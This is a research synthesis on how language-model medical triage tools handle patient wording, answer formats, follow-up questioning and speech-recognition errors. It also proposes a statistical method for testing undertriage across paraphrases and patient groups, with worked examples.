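| Qwen: hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push toward caught hazards, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: push toward caught hazards, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

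The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases. Oddly, setting the hazard concepts to zero worked better than raising them, but no better than setting random concepts to zero. After the random change, Steerling detected 31% of the hazards it had originally missed and 38% of those it had caught, so its first answer did little to predict its second. The researchers had generated the original answers at a temperature of 1, so many of these changes may be normal variation between runs.

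Raising Qwen's hazard features changed nothing. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. The features may also have been poor, since an average of 1,455 were active for each word fragment, far too many for each to correspond to a clear idea.

The strong push toward caught hazards worked best, probably not by chance. At half that strength, it fixed ten more hazards than it disrupted, while a random push disrupted six more than it fixed. But the researchers calculated the push's direction from the same hazards they tested it on. The counts also exclude harmless messages, some of which may have become false alarms. And 60 of the 79 missed hazards were still missed.

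These results don't establish that Qwen recognized the hazards and failed to act. Steering would also fail if the probe had learned to detect words that signal a hazard but have little effect on Qwen's answers.

### Medical features under two answer formats

After the dispute over forced-choice testing, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), a team that included two Macquarie researchers, looked for the point at which a multiple-choice format changes a model's answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, first released in May, tested three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B) on the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes. For the main comparison, the team sent each patient-style message either alone or followed by instructions to reply with a letter from A to D.

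The format had no consistent effect on accuracy. Gemma 4B scored 55.0% with letters and 71.7% in prose, but Gemma 12B fell from 81.7% with letters to 71.7% in prose, and Qwen from 75.0% to 68.3%. (A program that always recommended a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would score 63%, because 38 of the 60 cases accept that answer.)

To compare what happened inside the models, the researchers selected three features per model that were active on medical text and mostly silent on other requests, such as how often to feed a puppy. They recorded each feature's highest activation in the two formats, divided the difference by the average of the two values, and averaged the results across features. Here are Gemma 4B's values for one case:

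| Medical feature | With letter instructions | Message alone | Difference divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12570 | 2,066 | 2,081 | 0.007 |
| 893 | 3,277 | 3,285 | 0.002 |
| 12845 | 2,014 | 2,026 | 0.006 |

The average is 0.005 out of a maximum of 2, so the features hardly changed between formats. A feature would score 2 if it were active in one format and inactive in the other. Across all cases, the medical features averaged 0.004 in Gemma 4B and 0.003 in Gemma 12B, compared with 0.276 and 0.123 for random features of similar strength. Medical features also changed less than random ones in Qwen, though the size of the difference varied between analyses.

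This is weaker evidence than it seems. These models process text from left to right, so instructions that follow the patient's message can't affect activations on it. Medical features almost always peaked within the message, where their activations had to be the same in both formats. The random features often peaked on the instructions, which only one format contained. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared only the activations on the message, the random features barely changed either, with an average change of 0.006 in Gemma 4B. In some earlier layers of Gemma 12B, the medical features changed more than the random ones.

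Medical features also indicate that a text is about health, not that the patient is in danger, so the researchers trained separate probes to identify the 28 cases for which emergency care was an acceptable answer. The probes' area under the curve was 0.95 to 1.00 on the patient's message. At the last word fragment before the answer, it fell to about 0.87 in Gemma 4B, 0.80 to 0.84 in Gemma 12B and roughly 0.5 in Qwen, which is no better than chance.

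The high scores are probably inflated. The 60 messages are 30 scenarios in two versions each, and both versions have the same label. The researchers held out one message at a time, so the probe could train on the other version of the same scenario and recognize the illness instead of the urgency. Qwen's low score before the answer is also hard to interpret, because its letter answers still varied with severity. It got five of the eight mildest cases right and 75% of those for which emergency care was acceptable. Information about urgency must have affected those answers in a way the probe didn't detect.

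The best evidence of a failure to act came from Gemma 4B. In 13 cases, it correctly recommended care within 24 to 48 hours when answering in prose, but chose B, an appointment in the coming weeks, when answering with a letter. The researchers then tried every other way of assigning the four letters to the four recommendations, and average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%. Because the patient's words stayed the same, much of the problem lay in turning a judgement into a letter. Gemma 4B chose the emergency department in only 2 of these 1,380 runs, however, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean it handled emergencies well.

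### A readable signal may not be one the model uses

Activations contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the answer. A probe could probably learn to detect whether a message contains a question mark, but this wouldn't show that the model bases urgency on punctuation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features most closely aligned with a probe for true and false statements weren't necessarily the ones that drove the model's behavior. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one way to check, which is to remove the signal and measure whether the answers get worse. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed or reversed the features associated with the answer format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

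Probes can also depend on wording. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an honesty probe had an area under the curve of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much better result, 0.926, for a probe that identifies correct answers, but its paraphrases only added stock openings such as "To be precise", a far smaller change than patients make. Neither study concerned triage, but they suggest that a hazard probe needs testing on new wording before being treated as a measure of what the model recognized.

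Basu and Fraile Navarro examined the activations of models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which are far behind the best current systems. Some newer models do show a gap between recognizing evidence and acting on it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer care, reports that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, models identified the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't follow it in their final decision. In triage, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could pick out warning signs from later in a conversation, while smaller open models gave the correct urgency level a lower probability as the conversation went on.

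These studies don't show why a patient's wording changes a model's answer. Basu and colleagues didn't reword their cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues included both structured and patient-style messages, but in their main comparison they kept the patient's words the same and changed the answer format. A model that recognized the danger but failed to act in one of these tests could still misread the danger when a patient uses unfamiliar words.

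### An experiment with reworded complaints

In the closest existing experiment, *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave nine models a chest X-ray with a yes/no question and several paraphrases, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax". Flip rates, which measure how often rewording changed the answer, ranged from 3% to 37%. They studied 158 flips in MedGemma 4B and found one internal feature that varied with how the question was framed. Removing its contribution fully reversed 15% of these flips, while holding it at a fixed level reduced the flip rate by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The feature therefore affected the answers, but most flips must have had other causes as well. However, these were specialist questions about an image, not patients' descriptions of their own symptoms.

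A similar experiment on triage would need an open model, whose activations researchers can read and change, and could proceed as follows:

1. Write each complaint in several ways that clinicians agree contain the same facts, plus a version that leaves out an important warning sign.
2. Train a danger probe on some illnesses and test it on others, keeping all versions of a complaint together. A useful probe should give similar scores to paraphrases that receive the same answer, and a lower score when the warning sign is missing.
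3. Run every version repeatedly and find paraphrases that reliably receive different urgency levels. If the probe's score falls along with the urgency, that points to misreading. If the score stays the same, that points to a failure to act.
4. Copy activations from the wording that received the right answer into a run of the wording that received the wrong one, and see whether the answer changes. As controls, copy activations from an unrelated case and from another wording that also received the wrong answer.

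The copying step tests what causes the wrong answer, which the probe can't do alone. If copying activations from the end of the patient's message restores the right answer, the model probably misread the wording that led to the wrong one. If only activations from after the triage instructions restore it, the model probably failed while choosing an urgency level. Copying from the last step would prove little, because by then the activations largely determine the answer.

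A probe that passed these tests could be useful even if steering never works. Basu and colleagues suggest running one alongside the model to flag likely errors for a person to review. But a probe that depends on words like "overdose" could miss the same patients the model misses.

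## Telephone and chat triage: what follow-up questions repair

A triage nurse rarely has to decide from one message, because she can ask about whatever the patient left out. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation from a South Korean emergency department. The patient first says only that there was blood in the stool. The nurse asks when, and the patient says seven o'clock the day before. She guesses the evening, and the patient corrects her. Her further questions establish facts that no rewording of the first message would have revealed: the whole toilet turned red, this happened three times, and the patient has high blood pressure, diabetes and a history of thyroid cancer.

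Nurses at call centers have had this kind of conversation with patients by telephone for decades, and older self-triage software has reached millions of people. Naved and Luo (2025) reviewed the self-triage tools on the websites of 647 US health systems and found that none of those health systems had yet published a language model for handling patients' own reports.

Follow-up questions could have helped in the Oxford headache case, where one writer never mentioned the sudden onset. But they help only if the nurse or program asks the right ones and the answers affect the decision.

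### People write less to a chatbot

Patients may leave out more when they think a machine will read their message. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in May 2026, Moritz Reis of the University of Würzburg and his colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to write simulated reports of unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms to either an AI chatbot or a human doctor. Those who believed they were writing to a chatbot wrote reports that were less useful for judging urgency.

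Reports written for a doctor averaged 255.6 characters and those for a chatbot averaged 228.7, according to Bartsch (2026) in *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers*. The difference is only about 27 characters, but that is enough room for a fact like "it came on suddenly." The averages don't show whether people left out such facts or just a greeting, so the chatbot reports' lower usefulness scores are better evidence of a problem. Language models assigned those scores using measures that physicians had validated. If the models tended to reward longer reports, the scores would partly measure length.

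The same trend appeared among participants who really had the symptoms. Wilfried Kunde, who led the research, suggests that people expect a machine to match them to a standard pattern and overlook what is particular to them. Worries about privacy may also contribute. The researchers recommend showing users examples of detailed descriptions and having the chatbot ask for missing information. Their experiment compared written reports, so it can't show how much of the gap would remain after a few follow-up questions. People who distrust the chatbot might answer those briefly too.

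This also affects how far the results of the MIT experiments apply to chatbots. Many of the messages were Reddit posts written for human clinicians, so they may contain more information than patients would give a chatbot.

### How a protocol turns a complaint into questions

Telephone services usually give their staff a protocol for each complaint, such as the seven questions about chest pain in TRACE. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a chatbot at the University of California San Diego that follows protocols in a similar way. *Nature Health* published the study in April 2026.

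The protocols are 100 flowcharts adapted from a family medical guide that the American Medical Association published in 2011. Together they contain 930 yes/no questions. A conversation goes as follows:

1. The chatbot asks for the patient's sex, age and main concern.
2. A search program converts this information and the description of every flowchart into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. It passes the ten closest flowcharts to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.
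3. GPT-4o-mini picks one flowchart. If it finds none suitable, the chatbot advises the patient to seek medical attention.
4. The chatbot asks the flowchart's first question. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds unsure.
5. After a clear yes or no, the chatbot moves to the next question. Otherwise it repeats the question or asks the patient to confirm.
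6. The last step gives advice, such as self-care, a doctor's appointment or emergency care.

The first question in the flowchart for abdominal pain is whether the patient has had similar pain that comes and goes. "No, this is the first time" counts as a clear no. If the patient says "I doubt it", the chatbot should confirm the answer before moving on.

The patient's wording can affect which flowchart the chatbot chooses and how it interprets each reply. Wording affects the final advice less than it would in an ordinary chatbot, because a calm "yes" and a frightened "yes" lead to the same next question. A relative's reassurance has no effect unless it changes the choice of flowchart or GPT-4o-mini misclassifies it as an answer.

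The chatbot's own wording matters too, because a model rewrites each question in friendlier language before the patient sees it. If it changed "severe pain" to "some discomfort", a truthful yes could lead to the wrong branch of the flowchart. Liu and colleagues tested how the system chose flowcharts and interpreted replies, but not how it rewrote questions.

### Choosing the right flowchart

To test the first choice, four language models each wrote 20 opening messages for every flowchart, half brief and half at least 50 words long. The table shows the percentage of messages for which the chatbot chose the intended flowchart, and how well each of its two components did separately.

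| Model that wrote the messages | Search alone | GPT-4o-mini alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 84.7 | 90.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89.8 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 76.7 | 72.4 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 75.6 | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| Average | 82.1 | 78.4 | 84.7 |

The flowcharts and the software were the same in every row, so the range from 79.6% to 90.6% must come from the messages. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemini and DeepSeek wrote more generic messages. Generic messages contain fewer facts, so the difference isn't an effect of paraphrase. Still, a test with only GPT-4o's messages would have made the chatbot look considerably better.

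The search returned the right flowchart among its five closest matches 97.7% of the time, so in most of the failures GPT-4o-mini was given the right flowchart and chose another. Some of the confusions look fairly harmless, such as choosing the flowchart for heavy periods when a patient complained of painful and heavy ones. In other cases the patient's age caused the error. A feverish baby who kept rubbing her ear was sent to the flowchart for crying infants instead of the one for earache. Distracting details in the opening message accounted for roughly a sixth of the errors.

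The test messages also had faults. One sample for the chest pain flowchart is from an eight-year-old who says her "tummy hurts", so choosing a flowchart for stomach pain would have counted as an error. The true success rate on sensible messages may therefore be somewhat higher than 84.7%. But real patients may write messages that are harder to classify than the test messages, which were written by a model that had just read the flowchart's description.

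### Why a wrong first choice survives correct steps

One of the invented patients, a 12-year-old girl, reported a "strange, uncomfortable feeling" in her chest. She said it wasn't exactly pain and that it was making her a bit anxious. The chatbot chose the flowchart for anxiety instead of the one for chest pain.

Mentioning anxiety did not change the patient's symptoms, but it determined which symptoms the chatbot would ask about. From then on, the chatbot could interpret every reply correctly and still never ask the chest pain questions. An adult with acute coronary syndrome who doesn't call her discomfort pain might write the same message.

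Becker's Hospital Review reports that the chatbot followed the steps with more than 99% accuracy in over 30,000 simulated patient interactions. Each interaction was one reply to one question, not a complete conversation. The four models each wrote 37,200 replies, in styles ranging from a plain "Nope" to remarks about tidying a closet.

The chatbot's 99.1% accuracy on these replies mostly measures how often it avoided moving on by mistake. Liu and colleagues counted a misread reply as acceptable if the chatbot classed it as uncertain, because it would then ask again. When replies were vague, the chatbot moved on correctly only 23% of the time, asked for confirmation 76% of the time and moved on wrongly 0.3% of the time. Asking for confirmation is sensible, but patients would have to answer many questions twice, and the test doesn't show whether their second answers would be any clearer.

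Short replies caused more wrong moves, at 1.9%. Some questions can also confuse because they ask two things at once, such as whether the patient is over 50 and has pain in the ankle, knee or hip. When the reply was "Absolutely", GPT-4o-mini judged that the patient hadn't answered.

The two accuracy figures can be combined into a rough estimate for a complete conversation. Suppose a patient has to answer six questions, errors are independent, and any error leads to the wrong advice. The chance of reaching the right advice is then

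$$0.847 \times 0.991^6 \approx 0.80$$

Interpreting every reply correctly would raise this to only 85%, while choosing the right flowchart every time would raise it to 95%. The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because two flowcharts can end in the same advice, but it still shows that most of the possible improvement would come from choosing the flowchart better.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot can't detect or recover from a wrong flowchart. They suggest showing patients the three closest matches, which included the right one 95.3% of the time. This would help someone who recognizes the better description. But a patient who already believes her chest feels strange because she is anxious might choose the anxiety flowchart.

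Another option is to ask a few questions about signs of danger before choosing a flowchart, as the TRACE assistants did when they checked consciousness and breathing first. Breathlessness or fainting could then lead to urgent advice whatever the patient called the problem. A chatbot could also repeat its search for a flowchart after every few answers and switch if another one matched better.

### Later answers that models fail to use

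A flowchart uses every answer, but a language model that reads a conversation and assigns an urgency level by itself can give too little weight to what comes after the opening complaint. Srirag and colleagues tested this in a September 2026 study with 475 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient. Programs generated 425 of them from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote the other 50.

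Six models had to assign an ESI level at five points in the conversation. The first was after four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and the last was after the whole conversation. The models didn't ask the questions, so the study tests whether they use the answers a nurse got.

The researchers measured agreement with the reference labels by quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

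Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of patients with reference level $i$ to whom the model gave level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance; the scores aren't percentages of correct answers. Because the formula squares the distance between levels, confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing level 1 with level 2.

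The table gives the models' scores for the simulated conversations. The first column of figures gives their scores when they received the structured hospital record instead.

| Model | Hospital record | After the chief complaint | After the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
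| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |

No model improved by more than chance could explain as the conversation went on, and the two Qwen models got worse. Scores were generally higher on the conversations that clinicians had written, but again they didn't clearly improve in later turns. Extended reasoning didn't solve the problem either. All six models undertriaged the most urgent patients at every point, and most of their answers were level 2 or 3.

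Srirag and colleagues then altered the conversations to find out which turns mattered:

- Deleting the opening turns with the chief complaint lowered the first score by 0.03 to 0.21.
- Moving those turns to the end had the same effect until they appeared, after which the scores returned almost to normal.
- Jumbling the order of the turns lowered the first score by 0.09 to 0.25, but the final score by less than 0.03.
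- Deleting later turns made almost no difference.

The researchers conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, meaning that they choose an urgency level from the opening and hardly adjust it. They write that the loss from deleting the complaint persists to the end of the conversation. Their detailed figures support this for the two Qwen models and the smaller Gemma, but for Claude, GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma, the loss had shrunk to 0.02 or less by the end, which is indistinguishable from zero.

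Those three models could apparently score about as well from the rest of the conversation as from all of it. "Anchoring" is therefore a doubtful description of their final answers, because if they had relied too heavily on whatever came first, moving the complaint to the end should also have lowered their final scores. The figures better support the simpler conclusion that the complaint and the later answers together gave the models little more information than either did alone.

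Three clinicians did far better than the models on 50 of the simulated conversations, scoring 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. At each point they could choose a triage level or wait for more information. Under the same rules, the best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295. GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215.

The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models before deciding. Across all the simulated conversations, GPT-5.5 had decided in 55% of cases by the second of the five points. But deciding early can't explain the whole gap, because the models also scored poorly when they had to read to the end.

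All three clinicians co-authored the paper, though they never saw the reference labels or the models' answers. One had only three months of emergency department experience but still scored highly. This suggests that the simulated cases were clearer than real ones, which makes the models' results more worrying.

### Real conversations from three Korean hospitals

Google Research's *SymptomAI* criticizes tests on curated cases because ordinary patients give incomplete information and differ in how well they understand medical terms, so it studies prototype chatbots in everyday use. The TRACE patients contacted a real out-of-hours service, but the TRACE data contain coded answers rather than the patients' own words.

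The Korean study used the words of real patients, although they spoke to a nurse face to face rather than by telephone. Three university hospitals recorded the conversations between July and September 2022. Lee and colleagues gave 1,057 unsummarized Korean transcripts to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all since replaced by newer ones. The models had to separate urgent patients (level 3 on the five-level Korean scale) from less urgent ones (levels 4 and 5). The hospitals didn't record patients at the two most urgent levels because asking for their consent could have delayed treatment.

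A basic prompt asked only for a triage level. A longer prompt gave three examples and told the model to infer severity from the conversation and avoid undertriage when in doubt. The table shows percentage results for three of the models.

| Model and prompt | Urgent patients recognized | Less urgent patients recognized | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic | 67.9 | 88.9 | 73.8 |
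| Gemini 2.5 Flash, longer | 89.2 | 33.1 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, basic | 90.9 | 23.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, longer | 85.0 | 42.2 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4.1, basic | 81.3 | 42.9 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4.1, longer | 72.4 | 58.1 | 68.4 |

Lee and colleagues describe the models as accurate, but always answering "urgent" would have been nearly as accurate as the best model, because 72.0% of the patients were urgent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still more useful than that, because with the basic prompt it could distinguish many of the urgent patients from the non-urgent ones.

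The longer prompt led Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch about 160 more urgent patients and raise about 165 more false alarms, so its accuracy hardly changed. It had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which missed more urgent patients despite the prompt's instruction to avoid undertriage.

The reference labels came from the triage nurses. Emergency physicians agreed with these labels in 46 of 50 sampled cases and assigned a higher urgency in the other four.

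To learn why the models failed, the researchers read the 62 conversations in which GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini 2.5 models all gave the same answer and disagreed with the nurse. They blamed the nurse in four of these. In 25 of the others, the models had overtriaged the patient, and 13 of those patients had a minor injury and had mentioned pain or bleeding. The researchers suspect that the models give too much weight to words such as "bleeding" and "head injury". This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing or replacing the words.

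The models undertriaged the other 33 patients. A clinic or another hospital had referred twelve of them, but the transcripts didn't mention this. A single question ("Did a doctor send you here?") might have corrected these errors, but the models could only read the transcripts. The researchers also attribute some undertriage to patients who played down their symptoms. Follow-up questions may help less with these patients, because someone who calls severe pain "not too bad" may also play down their next answer.

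### When the software mishears the caller

The Korean models used transcripts that two specialist companies had prepared and checked. A telephone service would need speech recognition software to turn the caller's voice into text, and the triage model would receive the software's mistakes as if the caller had said them.

Lee and colleagues cite a character error rate of about 5.2% for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on recordings of emergency department conversations. The rate is

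$$\text{error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of characters that the software substitutes, deletes and inserts, and $N$ is the number of characters in the correct text. In a report of 256 characters, the average length of those that the Würzburg participants wrote for a doctor, this would mean about 13 wrong characters.

Most such mistakes would probably be harmless, but a few could change the complaint. If "I can't feel my arm" becomes "I can feel my arm", even a triage model that handles paraphrase perfectly would give the wrong answer, because the text no longer mentions the numbness.

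The average can also hide large differences between callers. It would still be 5.2% if the error rate were 3% for nine in ten callers and 25% for the tenth. If the tenth caller speaks with an accent or dialect that the software handles badly, the protocol may be wrong from the first sentence, and the caller may not know why the questions seem irrelevant. The overall figure for Whisper doesn't show whether this happens. Lee and colleagues also didn't connect speech recognition to their triage models, so they couldn't measure how many urgency levels its errors would change.

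Repeating an answer back to the caller can catch some of these errors. The Korean nurse did this when she asked "7 p.m.?" and learned that the bleeding had begun in the morning. Software could also read back the main complaint before it chooses a protocol, because a mistake at that point would affect every question that follows.

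## How to test a triage model across patient wordings

Speech recognition errors, missing symptoms and changes of tone can all alter the urgency that a model assigns, and a useful test has to tell them apart. The MIT researchers had physicians judge altered messages, but software had written the alterations. The Oxford participants chose their own words, but they also chose which facts to report. A hospital or developer could combine the strengths of the two designs in six steps:

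1. Choose the cases, with many more emergencies than a service normally receives.
2. Collect several wordings of each case from real patients of varied backgrounds.
3. Have clinicians rate the messages without knowing which ones belong to the same case, and keep the wordings they find equally urgent.
4. Send each wording to the tool repeatedly.
5. Report undertriage for each wording and each group of patients.
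6. Repeat the test after every change to the model or its instructions.

The clinicians should finish their ratings before anyone sees the tool's answers. Otherwise, someone who sees a bad answer may be tempted to decide that the patient's message was unclear.

### Choosing the cases

Emergencies are rare among ordinary patient messages, so a random sample contains too few of them to measure undertriage. Zhou and Li tried to include more by scoring about 110,000 messages for emergency keywords, but only 26 of the 300 messages in their final test set were emergencies.

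Keyword searches also tend to miss patients who don't use the expected words, and a test of wording needs those patients. It would be better to start with people whose doctors later confirmed an emergency, then find what they first wrote or said.

The test also needs mild cases, because a tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would never undertriage anyone. If emergencies are more common in the test set than in real use, the tool's emergency flags will look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose a tool flags 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags 10% of other cases. If half the test cases are emergencies, 90% of its flags will be correct. In a service where 2% of messages are emergencies, only about 16% will be correct.

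### Collecting wordings from patients

Two patients with the same illness rarely have exactly the same symptoms, so a tester can't simply pair their messages. One solution is to list the clinical facts of a real patient's case and ask other people, ideally ones who have had similar symptoms, to report those facts in their own words. Presenting the facts through an interview, a recording or pictures would influence their choice of words less than a written scenario would.

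The people who write the test messages should vary in age, education, first language and dialect, and should type in their usual script. They should also believe that a chatbot will read their messages, since the Würzburg participants wrote less useful reports when they believed this. Language models can supply extra wordings cheaply, but a single model used to write every patient's message won't reproduce the writing habits of hundreds of people.

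Some writers will leave out a fact. The tester should keep those messages in a separate set and check whether the tool asks for the missing fact and what it advises if the patient never supplies it.

### Confirming that the wordings are equally urgent

Each clinician should see only one wording of a case, mixed in with messages about other cases, and assign it an urgency level. Asking clinicians to list the facts behind their decision helps check whether the wordings convey the same facts. If those who read one wording mention sweating and those who read another don't, the second message may have lost that fact, even if both groups choose the same level.

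A smaller panel of clinicians will throw out more good paraphrases, because its verdicts on two equivalent wordings will differ by chance more often. Suppose each clinician has a 0.9 probability of calling a certain message an emergency, and the same probability for a true paraphrase of it. The majority verdicts on the two wordings would differ about 5% of the time with three clinicians per message, and about 2% of the time with five.

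A different panel should provide the human comparison, to avoid the selection effect that made the MIT physicians look stable.

A language model shouldn't set the reference labels. Zhou and Li had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the first labels for their 300 test messages, then reviewed them and changed 114 (38%).

### A worked example with three wordings

The case, messages and results in this example are invented. A 58-year-old has had pressure in the middle of the chest for half an hour, spreading to both arms, with sweating. Clinicians have rated all three wordings an emergency. The tester sends each wording to the tool ten times, starting a new conversation each time and shuffling the order so that a busy hour on the server doesn't affect one wording more than the others.

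| Invented wording | "Emergency" answers | Expected disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| "I've had pressure in the middle of my chest for half an hour. It spreads to both arms and I'm sweating." | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| "For the last 30 minutes something has been pressing on the middle of my chest. It spreads into both my arms, and I'm sweaty." | 9 of 10 | 0.18 |
| "im sweating and its spreading to both arms, like something pushing on the middle of my chest, half an hour now" | 4 of 10 | 0.48 |

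The detection rate is the share of runs in which the tool answers "emergency". It averages 76.7% across the three wordings, but the lowest rate, for the third message, is only 40%, so the tool would undertriage a patient who wrote that message 60% of the time.

Some of these changed answers would occur even if every patient used the same words. If $p_i$ is the detection rate for wording $i$, two runs of that wording disagree with probability

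$$d_i = 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

which gives the last column of the table. The average is 0.22, and it measures run-to-run variation alone. For one run each of two different wordings, $i$ and $j$, the probability of disagreement is

$$d_{ij} = p_i(1-p_j) + p_j(1-p_i)$$

- First and second wordings: 1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10
- First and third: 1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60
- Second and third: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

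These average 0.427. The excess over run-to-run variation is 0.427 − 0.22 = 0.207, so wording accounts for nearly half of the disagreement. The excess also has a simple meaning, because a little algebra shows that

$$d_{ij} - \frac{d_i + d_j}{2} = (p_i - p_j)^2$$

The squared differences between the detection rates are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.25, and their average is again 0.207. The excess is zero only when every wording has the same detection rate.

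Ten runs give only a rough estimate of each rate. Even if the three true rates were equal, the observed rates would differ slightly by chance, and the excess would tend to be above zero. Multiplying the within-wording figure by $k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of runs, corrects for this. Here the within-wording figure becomes 0.22 × 10/9 = 0.244, and the excess falls to 0.182.

The tester should run the apparent worst wording again and report the new result, because a low score in ten runs may be partly due to chance. Four detections in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. If ten wordings all had a true rate of 90%, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them scored 7 or lower in ten runs.

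Taking the most common of several answers would make this tool more consistent but also more dangerous for some patients. With five runs per message, the detection rate would rise from 90% to 99% for the second wording but fall from 40% to 32% for the third.

### Reporting results by patient group

A tool can treat two groups very differently without any information about which group a patient belongs to. Suppose 80% of people in one hypothetical group write like the third message, and the rest are split evenly between the other two. The tool would detect 51% of their emergencies. In another group, where only 10% write like the third message, it would detect 90%.

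This is why the tester reports undertriage by both wording and group in step 5. The group figures show who is at risk, and the wording figures help explain why. The tester should also report overtriage, since a tool could avoid undertriaging a group by sending nearly everyone in it to hospital.

Detecting a small difference between groups takes many cases. If the true undertriage rates were 10% and 15%, and each group's messages came from separate cases, a test would need about 680 emergencies per group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Having people from both groups describe the same cases usually reduces that number, because the illness no longer varies between the groups.

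### How many cases a test needs

A tool that makes no errors in a test may still have a substantial error rate. If its true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 emergencies and no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1%. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. With the 26 emergencies in Zhou and Li's test set, a model that made no failures could still have a true failure rate of about 11%.

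Here $n$ counts cases, because rewordings of one case are not independent cases. A tool that handles one description of a heart attack will probably handle several others, and none of them shows how it would handle a stroke. The same goes for repeated runs. In the Mount Sinai team's extra test of four textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. If those were 128 independent cases, the bound would be about 2%. For four cases it is 53%. (The shortcut of 3/n works badly for so few cases, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

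Statisticians sometimes use a middle course. With $n$ cases and $m$ wordings of each, the effective number of cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results for wordings of the same case. Thirty cases with ten wordings each count as 30 cases if $\rho$ is 1, as 55 if it is 0.5 and as 300 if it is 0. But a test without failures contains no information about $\rho$, so the safe choice is to count only the 30 cases and accept a bound of about 10%.

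The calculation also assumes that the tester drew the cases at random from the emergencies the service will receive. Three hundred easy cases would give the same bound but much less assurance that the model is safe.

With a fixed budget, it usually makes sense to test more cases with fewer wordings and runs. Thirty cases with ten wordings and ten runs each require 3,000 answers, as do 300 cases with five wordings and two runs each. The larger set lowers the bound from about 10% to 1%. Two runs reveal little about any single wording, but across 1,500 wordings they give a good estimate of average run-to-run variation. The tester can then do extra runs on the wordings that look worst.

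### A more consistent tool that undertriaged more

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) used SAFE-Triage to compare two triage tools. SAFE-Triage is a set of tests that combines clinicians' ratings, automatic measures, a language model's ratings and simulations of dangerous or rare illnesses. One tool used GPT-5.2 for the whole job. The other, a "rule-augmented" tool, used a statistical formula to calculate the ESI level and a language model mostly to write the text around it.

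| | GPT-5.2 | Rule-augmented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the ESI level (40 cases, 20 runs each) | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Correct ESI level (10,030 other cases) | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Undertriage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Undertriage, patients at level 1 | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Undertriage, acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |

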